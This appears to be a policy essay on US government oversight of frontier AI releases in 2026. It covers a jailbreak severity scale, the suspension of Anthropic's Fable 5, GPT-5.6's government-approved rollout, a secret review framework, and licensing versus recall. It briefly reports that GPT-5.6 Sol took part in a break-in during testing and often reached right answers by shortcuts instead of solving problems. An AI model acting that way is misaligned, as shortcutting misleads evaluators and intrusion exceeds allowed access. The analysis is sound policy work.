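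Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. how much a jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort an attacker needs to use it
4. how easily someone could discover or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because it seems to have required little skill. An agreed scale would have given both sides something more specific to argue about on 12 June. The scores would be more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned them, since a company has an interest in rating its own product's faults as minor.

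Customers had to deal with the consequences immediately. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's software might call Fable 5 indirectly, through a sales platform or a coding tool, without the company realising. If the government had restored access only for Americans, a company with one foreign contractor might have had to control who could use each of those tools. The law firm also advised customers not to assume they could switch to another model straight away, because contracts or industry rules might require them to test it first.

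### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved organisations

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release, but didn't expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

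The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the push for a phased release came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. According to the same article, Altman then told employees in a memo that officials would have to approve each customer individually until the wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that he also discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch.

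On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 organisations. The limit covered all three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI didn't name the organisations or say what kinds they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

The government was mainly concerned about the model's cyber abilities, and OpenAI's results gave some reason for that concern. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Sol as the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical level. The company also acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for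 a phased release.

OpenAI objected mainly to the government's control over access. It said the process should not become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. The company complied because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, and because it wanted to help design a process the government could repeat for later models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position.

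CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

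The official's description is legally correct, since the executive order rules out mandatory approval and no public record shows a binding order to OpenAI, but it is harder to accept as an account of OpenAI's choice. Two weeks earlier, the same administration had forced a competitor's models off the market. Any company receiving a request from Lutnick after that would have wondered what might happen if it refused. Lutnick himself used the language of permission about Anthropic's model, writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

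The thirteen-day delay was modest, and OpenAI used the time to look for cases where its safeguards blocked legitimate work. But the 20 organisations the government approved were unlikely to resemble OpenAI's ordinary customers. The review also covered only part of the danger, since restricting who could buy the model did not stop Sol from taking part in the Hugging Face break-in during OpenAI's own tests.

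### The unpublished framework

The executive order required a framework, which officials presented on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House decided not to publish it, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

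What outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds several details:

- The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
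- Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it.
- During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and its own employees have only limited access.

Limits on employees' access would address a weakness of the GPT-5.6 review by preventing a company from using a model freely while officials were still examining it. But a month of restricted access would slow a developer's research as well as its sales, so a company might submit its models later or not at all.

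The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is odd because a review before release would be most valuable for them. After release, an order like the one against Fable 5 would come too late. One practical reason for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers don't welcome the exemption, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have official approval. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

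There are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models on them, and a published threshold might reveal which attacks the United States is least able to stop. These are reasons to withhold the tests and perhaps the exact scores, but not to keep the public from knowing which officials decide, how long they have, or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

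That last omission has commercial consequences, since a trusted partner gets a powerful tool before its competitors. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that groups from the left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the government's standards institute, NIST, publish the criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. It proposes that the assessments be checked by independent research centres, which already do classified work for the government. This would take more time but could catch mistakes that the public would never see.

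According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing and says it is unclear whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. This uncertainty affects bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which can test a model before release only if its developer provides access.

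### Voluntary review, licensing and recall compared

A government that wants more control over releases can ask developers to submit models, require a licence for each release, or recall dangerous models after developers have released them freely. The table compares these approaches and gives examples from American and EU rules where they exist.

| | Voluntary review | Licensing | Recall after release |
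|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 30 days in the US, before trusted partners get the model | Weeks to years, and every covered model has to wait | The same evening for Fable 5. Up to 15 working days after an EU country's regulator issues an order |
| Evidence required | Classified tests in the US, with no published standard | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The authority should have to show a danger. For Fable 5, it published no evidence |
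| Right of appeal | None, though a developer can refuse to take part | Usually written reasons and a review by a court | Full access to the courts in the EU, but very limited under US export law |
| Main risk of misuse | Private pressure on companies and favours for chosen customers | Delays that protect established firms from new ones | Sudden orders that punish or intimidate a company |

Suppose developers release 20 leading models a year and one of them is dangerous. A licence that takes 30 days would delay the 19 safe models by a total of 570 days. If the government relied on recall instead and took 10 days to notice the danger and act, the public would have the safe models immediately and the dangerous one for 10 days. Licensing is worth the delay only if a day with the dangerous model does more than 57 times as much harm as a day without a safe one. That seems unlikely for a chatbot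 that flatters its users, but quite possible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For open weights, the exposure wouldn't end after 10 days, so the case for a check before release is much stronger.

This calculation assumes that the licensing body recognises the dangerous model, which is far from certain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't settle on a score for how long the model could work alone. Sol often found shortcuts to the right answer without solving the problem, and depending on how METR counted these, the result was either 11.3 hours or more than 270. An official with 30 days to decide on a licence would need a rule for such results. Refusing a licence in doubtful cases might keep many safe models from ever getting one, but if officials granted it, a licence would be much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

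Licensing would also face legal obstacles in the United States. An agency would almost certainly need a new law from Congress, and developers could argue that the First Amendment protects what their models produce. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks free speech is the central legal question and expects the courts to decide the issues the suspension raised. But courts can be slow, and export law exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic got its models back within 19 days by negotiating, which was probably faster than winning a lawsuit would have been.

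Negotiation works less well for a company with fewer resources. Anthropic could assign researchers to build a new classifier, retest eight models and work with several government departments at once. A start-up with one product and three months of cash might have gone bankrupt before it got an answer. Bove describes another shutdown as a continuing risk even for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

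Critics disagree about whether the remedy is more law or less. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was building something more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration had built. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants formal oversight by a civilian agency that the public can question. She co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal framework.

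A statute could keep the speed of the June directive without most of its faults. For example, it could let an agency suspend a hosted model at once for seven days, but require written reasons within two days and a judge's approval for any extension. The agency would have to compare the model with others already on the market, and could restrict one ability instead of the whole product. Under these rules, officials in June would have had until the 19th to show a judge what Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 couldn't.
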